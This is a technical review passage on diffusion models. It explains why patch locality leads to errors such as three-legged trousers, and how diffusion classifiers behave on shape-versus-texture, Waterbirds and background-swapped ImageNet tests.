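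Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. One is locality, meaning that the guess at a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The other is equivariance, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is in the picture. They worked out the best possible guess under both restrictions. For pixel $q$ with surrounding patch $\Omega_q$, it is

$$\hat x_0(q)=\sum_p W_p(q)\,p_{\text{centre}},\qquad W_p(q)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{t,\Omega_q}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,p\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

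where $p$ runs over every patch of that size in every training image. Each pixel now takes an average of the centres of the patches that resemble its own surroundings. Pixels far apart can settle on different training images, and the result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches agree but the whole may match nothing in the training set.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The perfect denoiser can generate only those two images. With 3-by-3 patches, the formula can generate any black and white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and the number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

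With equivariance alone, the formula produces only shifted copies of training images. If the formula is only local, each part of a new picture has to resemble the same part of some training image, so a patch from the top left can't appear in the middle.

### How well the patch formula fits

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match:

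| Network | Training images | Patch formula | Perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | Objects (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Objects (CIFAR10) | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | Faces (CelebA) | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention | Objects (CIFAR10) | 0.77 | 0.48 |

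This fit is unusually good for a formula that predicts individual images and needs no training. But the formula isn't entirely independent of the networks, because the theory doesn't determine how large the patches should be, and the researchers chose the size that best matched the trained network at each noise level. The images are also only about 32 pixels a side. For the U-Net on CIFAR10, the fit dropped from 0.90 to 0.82 when the network took 20 generation steps instead of 150, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

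The best patch size shrinks as generation moves from coarse layout to fine detail, and it is less than about 5 pixels in roughly the last third of the process. Kamb and Ganguli use this to explain extra limbs. Their networks trained on clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. With a 5-pixel patch, one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. A faint smear left between two legs by the earlier steps could then sharpen into a third, because up close it resembles the edge of a leg. BagNets, the classifiers that average over small patches, have the corresponding weakness.

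The match on individual errors is good evidence for this explanation in small convolutional networks, because nothing else in the formula could produce a wrong count. Kamb and Ganguli don't report how often the errors occur or whether larger patches in the late steps make them rarer, though the second question would be easy to test with the formula.

Their other comparisons also link structure to information from farther away. Networks usually treat the area beyond an image's border as zeros, so a patch at the edge contains information about its position. When the researchers removed this cue by joining opposite edges, the networks trained on digits produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits. On faces, the U-Net drew better-structured images than the ResNet, whose output at each pixel depends on at most a 17-by-17 area. A version of the formula that keeps track of position fitted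 the U-Net's faces better (0.90 instead of 0.85).

The formula fits the U-Net with attention less well, as one would expect of a network that isn't limited to patches. Some of the network's images were incoherent and closely matched the formula's. More often, it produced a recognisable object that seemed to be carved out of the formula's mosaic, with a smoother background around it. This resembles what attention seemed to do for dogs' legs in GANs, though Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of the effect.

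### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, accept that locality matters but dispute where it comes from. They point out that a U-Net can usually use the whole image and that transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, yet both generate new pictures. They also object that a theory doesn't explain patch sizes if it has to measure them in a trained network.

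Their alternative starts from the best denoiser that is only allowed to be linear, known as the Wiener filter. It splits an image into principal components, which are the patterns along which the training images vary most, and multiplies the strength of each by

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of component $i$ in the training images and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise. (The whole result is also rescaled to undo the fading of the image.) With a noise variance of 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its strength, while one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%.

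In varied photographs, the strongest components are broad, smooth changes in brightness and colour, and nearby pixels are usually similar. The filter therefore estimates each pixel mostly from its neighbours, although its design doesn't restrict it to them. When the noise is heavy, the filter keeps only the broadest components, so it averages over a wide area. As the noise decreases, the filter keeps more components and the patches it averages over shrink, until it keeps nearly everything and each estimate depends mostly on the pixel itself. The patches shrink in this way because of the data.

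If this account is right, networks trained on different data should show different patterns of dependence between pixels, and they do. Networks trained on CIFAR10 showed simple local patterns. With a collection of centred faces, the guess at a pixel in one eye also depended on the other eye. Lukoianov and colleagues then made chosen pixels far apart correlate in the training images, using edits too slight for a person to see, and the trained network's pattern of dependence changed to match. This is their best evidence, because they changed the data rather than the architecture.

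They also report that the plain Wiener filter predicted the output of trained networks better than earlier formulas based on the perfect denoiser. Putting the patterns derived from the data into Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the best predictions and removed the need to fit a patch size. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this account and argues that hiding parts of the training images weakens excessive correlations, which changes how local the model is.

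*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) compares trained models with the perfect denoiser and finds that the models share a local bias. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), separately trained models often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even when they have different architectures or were trained on separate parts of one data set. This similarity is easier to explain if the data determine most of the pattern.

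The architecture still limits which correlations a network can use. A ResNet with a receptive field 17 pixels wide can't relate two eyes 20 pixels apart, however strongly they are correlated, and Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet generated less structured faces than their U-Net trained on the same images. Most likely, the data determine which pixels are useful, and the architecture determines which of those the network can use. Lukoianov and colleagues take a similar view in the revised version of their paper, where they describe the architecture's main role as capturing the patterns of locality in the data.

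If locality came only from convolution, using attention should remove the cause of extra limbs. But if it comes from the data, a network with attention may still rely on neighbouring pixels in the late steps, because they are the best evidence when little noise remains. The Wiener filter can't settle this by itself because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which can't capture a rule such as "exactly two legs" when the legs could be anywhere in the picture.

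### Structural errors in 2026

These theories concern small networks. Current text-to-image systems use attention and train on far more data, but they still make such errors. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) shows that generators without special training produce extra fingers, missing fingers and malformed faces. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests whether vision-language models notice such flaws, and in the flawed images collected for it, the errors were most often in hands and limbs.

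Researchers have no agreed rate for these errors, partly because they count different things. *SalArt-VQA* has separate categories for a wrong number of small parts, such as fingers or wheels, for missing or extra limbs, and for parts that are malformed but correctly counted and attached. *ArtifactLens* (2026) notes that one benchmark labels a hand as missing where others would label it as deformed. The flawed images in *SalArt-VQA* were also selected, so their number doesn't show how often a generator makes mistakes.

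The anatomical error rate in the study of human images comes closest to measuring how often generators make structural errors. It is the share of pictures that Gemini 3 Pro marks as failures. A picture with one extra finger counts the same as one with three arms, and the result depends on how well Gemini 3 Pro detects flaws. The rate is most useful for comparing versions of one generator on the same prompts. In such comparisons, preference training that favored anatomically sound pictures over ones with deliberately introduced faults reduced the rate substantially, including on prompts outside the training set.

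## Diffusion models used as classifiers

A diffusion model can also label an existing picture. A program adds noise to the picture, and the model predicts the noise once with the prompt "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog". If the first prediction is more accurate, the program labels the picture "cat". A model used this way is called a diffusion classifier.

Tests of diffusion classifiers have given results that are hard to reconcile. Some classify by shape about as consistently as people do, and one trained on Waterbirds was much less misled by the background than an ordinary classifier. But when the backgrounds of photographs were redrawn, a diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than a version of CLIP did.

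### Choosing a label by predicting noise

Two papers introduced the method in the same month: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. The program picks a noise level $t$ and an array of noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the noise with the image $x$ as in training. It gives the noisy image to the network once with each candidate prompt $c$ and records the squared error of each prediction. It then repeats this with other noise levels and arrays, averages the errors for each prompt, and chooses the prompt with the smallest average:

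$$\hat c = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

This works because the training loss is closely related to a lower bound on the log-probability of the image given the prompt. Up to a constant that is the same for every prompt,

$$\log p(x\mid c) \;\approx\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

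A smaller error therefore means a more probable image. If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' theorem the most probable label is the one that makes the image most probable. The formula is approximate, partly because it weights all noise levels equally, unlike the exact bound. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that equal weights gave better accuracy.

The errors under two prompts usually differ by very little. With one array of noise they might be 0.30 and 0.31, and with another 0.50 and 0.51. The program uses the same arrays for every prompt, because otherwise the variation between arrays would hide the difference between prompts. If only one noise level is tested, a medium level is the most informative, but spreading the tests evenly over all levels works best.

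The method is slow because the network has to run many times for every candidate label. Even when the program dropped unpromising labels early, Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to assign one photograph to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers therefore tend to test few images or few classes. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Stable Diffusion 2.0 was 61.4% accurate, compared with 76.8% for a large OpenCLIP model.

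### A shape bias of 99%

Jaini and colleagues tested diffusion classifiers on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, Imagen's matched the shape 99% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 93%. The average for people was 96%, compared with 21% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Imagen and the ResNet-50 differ in their training data, size and use of language, as well as in how they classify. CLIP is a closer comparison. Its shape bias was 57% with its usual set of 80 prompts, but 80% with the single prompt that Jaini and colleagues used for Imagen, "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. When both models used that prompt, Imagen's shape bias was 19 points higher than CLIP's, compared with 78 points higher than the ResNet-50's.

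Jaini and colleagues suggest that noise causes the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline, so a network that has to work with noisy images should learn to rely on larger structures. Across about 60 models, those better at recognising blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59).

To test this explanation, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the kind of noise used in diffusion training:

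| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

Training with noise lasted 300 epochs instead of 90, which may explain some of the first increase. The longer training can't explain the second increase, which came from adding noise during testing.

An ordinary classifier can therefore get much of this shape bias from noise, without learning to generate anything. But noise isn't the only cause, because Parti, a text-to-image model that builds a picture piece by piece without removing noise, had a shape bias of 92%. Low resolution may also have increased Imagen's shape bias, since Imagen received the images at only 64 pixels a side, too small to show much texture. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion received them at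 512 pixels.

### Waterbirds without the shortcut

Testing whether learning to generate pictures makes a classifier less dependent on backgrounds requires comparing models trained on the same images. Li, Kumar and Pathak did this on Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds in the training set appear on the matching background. They trained a diffusion model that takes a label, "waterbird" or "landbird", instead of a caption. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard classifiers, and its average accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 88.8%. Both the diffusion model and the classifiers started from random weights, but the diffusion model worked on images compressed by an autoencoder trained on other pictures.

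The proposed explanation is that an ordinary classifier learns little more from an image once the background is enough to label it, whereas a diffusion model still has to predict the noise added to the bird's pixels. The diffusion model can therefore keep lowering its loss by learning what bills and feet look like.

They tested this idea on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from comments that fitted the spurious pattern soon almost vanished, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then shrank. In a language model that generated comments from their labels, the gradients from the two groups stayed similar and rose slightly during training.

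A model might also learn better features simply by modelling the data, with or without the labels. To test this, Li, Kumar and Pathak moved the label from the start of each comment to the end, so that the model had to predict the comment without knowing the label, and then predict the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% of a model trained only to predict labels, while the model that received the label first scored 61.4%. Modelling the text therefore helped only when the model was given the label first.

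The diffusion model for Waterbirds was also much larger than the ResNet-50, with 395 million weights against 26 million. But larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and the three text models in the last comparison were the same size. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a simple compression of small patches, fitted only to the Waterbirds images, lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%. The autoencoder therefore accounts for some of the advantage, but accuracy without it was still nearly twice the standard classifier's.

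When Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy on Waterbirds, the diffusion model fell on the same trend line as the ordinary classifiers, but with higher accuracy on both measures. Its higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show that it used the background less than an equally accurate ordinary classifier would. On the celebrity faces in CelebA, the diffusion model was above the trend line.

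An earlier comparison on ImageNet also gave mixed results. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet as a classifier, and it was 79.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, it scored 30.2%, compared with 20.8% for the best ordinary classifier they tested. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, it scored 33.9%, compared with 39.1% for a ResNet-101 with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. The advantage on ImageNet-A may be partly because its photographs were selected from ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

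### When modelling the whole image doesn't help

A model that has to account for the whole image may still make poor use of the label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain this by treating a generative model as a way of compressing images. Knowing which of ten labels an image has can save at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Their model needed roughly 10,000 bits for a small colour photograph, so ignoring the label would increase that total by at most about 0.03%.

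Their model was a normalising flow, an older kind of generator that calculates an image's probability exactly. It correctly classified 96.9% of handwritten digits but only 56.8% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Adding a loss term that rewarded correct labels raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2% but made the model slightly worse at compressing the images. Diffusion models classify photographs far better than this, but they have just as little incentive to use the label, and their error also differs little between prompts.

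Li, Kumar and Pathak examined a simpler case in which they could vary the cues one at a time. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. A core feature, representing something like the bird, has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A spurious feature, representing something like the background, is $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the rest. Another 1,024 features are pure noise. Their generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, and their ordinary classifier was logistic regression.

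If the features vary independently within each class, linear discriminant analysis gives feature $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}}{v_i}$$

where $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\mu_i^{-}$ are its averages in the two classes and $v_i$ is its variance within a class. With enough data, a typical core feature contributes $2/\sigma^2$ to the score. The spurious feature has averages of $\pm 0.8B$ and a variance of $0.36B^2$, so it contributes $1.6B^2/0.36B^2$, or about 4.4, however large $B$ is.

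With $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature contributes about 89 to the score, and the spurious feature hardly matters. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the core feature contributes only 5.6. On the exceptions, where the two features disagree, the average score is about 1.1 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the classifier is right only about 63% of the time. The generative classifier therefore avoids the shortcut only when the core feature is consistent enough to outweigh the spurious one.

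The experiments support this. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and moderately strong noise features, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands of examples. With $\sigma = 0.6$, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the exceptions. It also did worse when the noise features were weak, because this made it harder for logistic regression to memorise individual examples. Li, Kumar and Pathak think Waterbirds is one of the cases that favour the generative classifier, but they infer this from the accuracies, because the variance of a feature such as "looking like a gull" is hard to measure.

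### A large drop on textured backgrounds

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has the same text encoder. They tested both on ImageNet-B, in which an image generator had redrawn the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. To limit computation, they used 20 classes with high-quality images and 525 pictures for each kind of background. They also added a version with the background removed.

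| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| From a prompt naming the class | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| From a caption of the original | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colours | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Textured backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 19.0 points and OpenCLIP's by 7.4. (Fathi and colleagues' summary puts OpenCLIP's drop at about 2 points, which doesn't match their table.)

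These drops may exaggerate the difference in how much the two classifiers depend on the background, because the diffusion classifier made more errors to begin with. Its errors rose from 45 pictures to 145, and OpenCLIP's rose from 13 to 52. The ratio of correct to incorrect answers fell by a factor of about four for both. The extra 100 errors would matter more than this ratio to someone using the classifiers, but the drop in points may partly reflect that the diffusion classifier's answers were less certain even on the original photographs.

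The pictures without a background give stronger evidence of a difference. Removing the background hardly affected OpenCLIP but lowered the diffusion classifier's score by 10 points. The original backgrounds may have helped the diffusion classifier identify the objects, or the cut-out objects may have been too unlike the pictures Stable Diffusion was trained on.

### How a large background can outweigh the object

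Fathi and colleagues attribute the drop to how a diffusion classifier adds up its errors. Every part of the picture counts equally, so a large background influences the result more than a small object does.

Suppose the object fills 20% of the picture. Under the right prompt, the average squared error is 0.10 on the object and 0.12 on the background. Under the wrong prompt, it is 0.14 on the object and 0.10 on the background. The totals are

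$$\text{right prompt: } 0.2\times0.10+0.8\times0.12=0.116$$

$$\text{wrong prompt: } 0.2\times0.14+0.8\times0.10=0.108$$

The classifier chooses the wrong prompt, although the right one fits the object much better. With these errors, it would choose the right prompt only if the object filled more than a third of the picture.

Fathi and colleagues tested the effect of object size on computer-made scenes of two to five objects, one clearly larger than the rest. Each classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. The diffusion classifier was right 95.3% of the time when the changed object was the large one, but 58.5% of the time when it was a small one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.8%. The captions' word order also changed between the two cases, but maps of the error looked nearly the same for either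 order, which suggests that size was the main cause.

The prediction error on the object was about 0.40 to 0.50 times the error on an ordinary background, and 0.25 to 0.35 times the error on a conflicting one. However, this doesn't show that the background determined the label. The classifier compares the errors under two prompts, so any error that is the same under both cancels out. Most of the total error could therefore be on the background while the object still decided the label. A more direct test would be to label the same pictures using only the error inside the object's outline. If accuracy on the textured backgrounds recovered, the likely cause of the original drop would be area weighting, in which larger regions contribute more to the total error.

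The problem should also depend on what the model has learned, although Fathi and colleagues call it intrinsic to this kind of scoring. Given a heavily noised picture of a landbird on water, a perfect model of Waterbirds would predict a forest under the label "landbird". Under lighter noise, the water is visible, and the model would predict water under either label because the training set includes some landbirds on water. The background errors then cancel. If the background's details don't otherwise depend on the label, the whole background contributes log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to the exact log-probability difference between the labels, whether it fills half the picture or nine tenths of it. A real model scored with equal weights only approximates this, and a model trained on few images of an object on unusual backgrounds may not approximate it well.

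### Why the results can differ

The tests changed different parts of the picture and compared models with different training:

| Test | What changes | Training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape against texture | Texture across the whole picture | Captioned web images for the generators, ImageNet labels for ResNet-50 | Shape answers as a share of shape and texture answers |
| Waterbirds | The pairing of bird and background | The same labelled pictures for both classifiers | Accuracy on the worst group |
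| ImageNet-B | The background, but not the object | Different sets of captioned web images | Accuracy |

A diffusion classifier can identify a cat by its outline rather than by the elephant-skin texture laid over it, and still be misled by the background. Noise might cause both effects. The elephant-skin texture covers the whole picture, so the classifier would probably have followed it if only area mattered. But noise hides fine detail, while a large area of colour remains visible. A classifier that relies on what remains visible should therefore be influenced less by fine texture than by a large, strongly coloured background. None of these studies tested this explanation. A test could change the overall colour of backgrounds while keeping their fine texture the same, then change the texture while keeping the colour the same.

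Waterbirds provides the best evidence about generative training because it is the only one of the three tests in which the classifiers learned from the same labelled pictures, and the diffusion model did better on it. On ImageNet-B, Stable Diffusion 2 was more easily misled than OpenCLIP, but this doesn't establish that learning to generate images is the reason. The difference could also come from the training data. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated that only 3.4% of ImageNet's test photographs would have passed the filters for Stable Diffusion 2.0's training set, mostly because the rest are too small.

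A diffusion classifier can lose accuracy simply because images are unfamiliar. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, generated pictures with three versions of Stable Diffusion and had people remove the failures. Each version was good at matching its own pictures to the right prompts but much worse with pictures from the other versions. The drop was largest for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although it is the best of the three at generating complex scenes. Some of the accuracy lost on textured backgrounds could therefore come from the images being unfamiliar rather than from an association between a background and a label.

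Familiarity can't explain the whole pattern in the ImageNet-B results. A version of Stable Diffusion also drew the backgrounds based on captions and class names, yet accuracy fell with the caption-based backgrounds and rose with those based on class names. The content of the backgrounds must have mattered as well.

The scoring also differed. Fathi and colleagues averaged the error in the predicted noise, giving every noise level the same weight. Jaini and colleagues used the error in the predicted image $\hat x_0$, which is related to it by

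$$\lVert x-\hat x_0\rVert^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The fraction is close to zero when there is little noise, so this score gives less weight to the noise levels at which fine detail is visible. Jaini and colleagues then multiplied the fraction by $e^{-7t}$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, which moves some of the weight back towards light noise. The balance between detail and layout therefore depends on both the scoring and the model.

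Jeong and colleagues found that choosing the weights for each noise level using 5% of a data set greatly reduced Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's losses on real photographs. When Fathi and colleagues repeated their background test on Stable Diffusion 3 with a representative subset of the pictures, the model's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7%. They take this as a sign that the dependence on background is general, but the evidence is weak because the model misclassified most of the original photographs. It would help to repeat the test with better noise-level weights, and to run the texture and background tests on the same model with the same scoring.

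### What this means for generated images

Classification and generation use the same noise predictions, so an association between an object and its background can affect both. If the word "duck" leads a model to predict water under heavy noise, its error will be lower for a duck on a lake than for a duck in a desert. The model will also add water when it generates a duck from pure noise. A diffusion classifier is therefore a plausible way to look for associations that cause problems in generation.

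But a model can be good at generating images and bad at classifying them, or the reverse. A perfect model of the Waterbirds training data would put 95% of its waterbirds on water, as the data do, and could still recognise a waterbird on land. A model also doesn't need to generate good images to classify well. Li, Kumar and Pathak's CelebA model had reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two labels, when the faces it generated still had obvious flaws.

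They also give a mathematical argument for this. Start with a generative model $p(x\mid y)$ and mix in pictures from some other source $q(x)$ that ignores the label:

$$\tilde p(x\mid y)=\lambda\,p(x\mid y)+(1-\lambda)\,q(x)$$

The second term is the same for every label, so it doesn't change which label is most probable for any picture, as long as $\lambda$ is above zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, 99% of the generated pictures would come from the other source, but the model would classify exactly as well as before.

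The two tasks also use different prompts. A diffusion classifier usually receives only the name of the object, while someone who wants a picture of a polar bear in a desert includes the desert in the prompt. Adding "in a desert" to every candidate prompt would show how much of a classifier's error comes from expecting the usual background. Generation also requires choices that classification does not, such as the strength of classifier-free guidance. An early layout mistake in generation affects every later step, but such mistakes can't build up in classification because each noisy picture is made from the real photograph.

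There is little direct evidence that diffusion models have the same weaknesses when classifying images as when generating them. Jaini and colleagues' models were poor at both drawing and recognising rotated objects. Fathi and colleagues had Stable Diffusion fully reconstruct a picture of a table and a round clock from the prompt "a square table and another object", and square shapes appeared on the clock. This matches a mistake their classifier made in assigning properties to objects, but it is a single example and doesn't involve the background. They leave a systematic comparison to future work. For backgrounds, that would mean measuring how strongly a model associates each object with its usual setting when it classifies, and checking whether the objects with the strongest associations are the ones it most often fails to draw in other settings.
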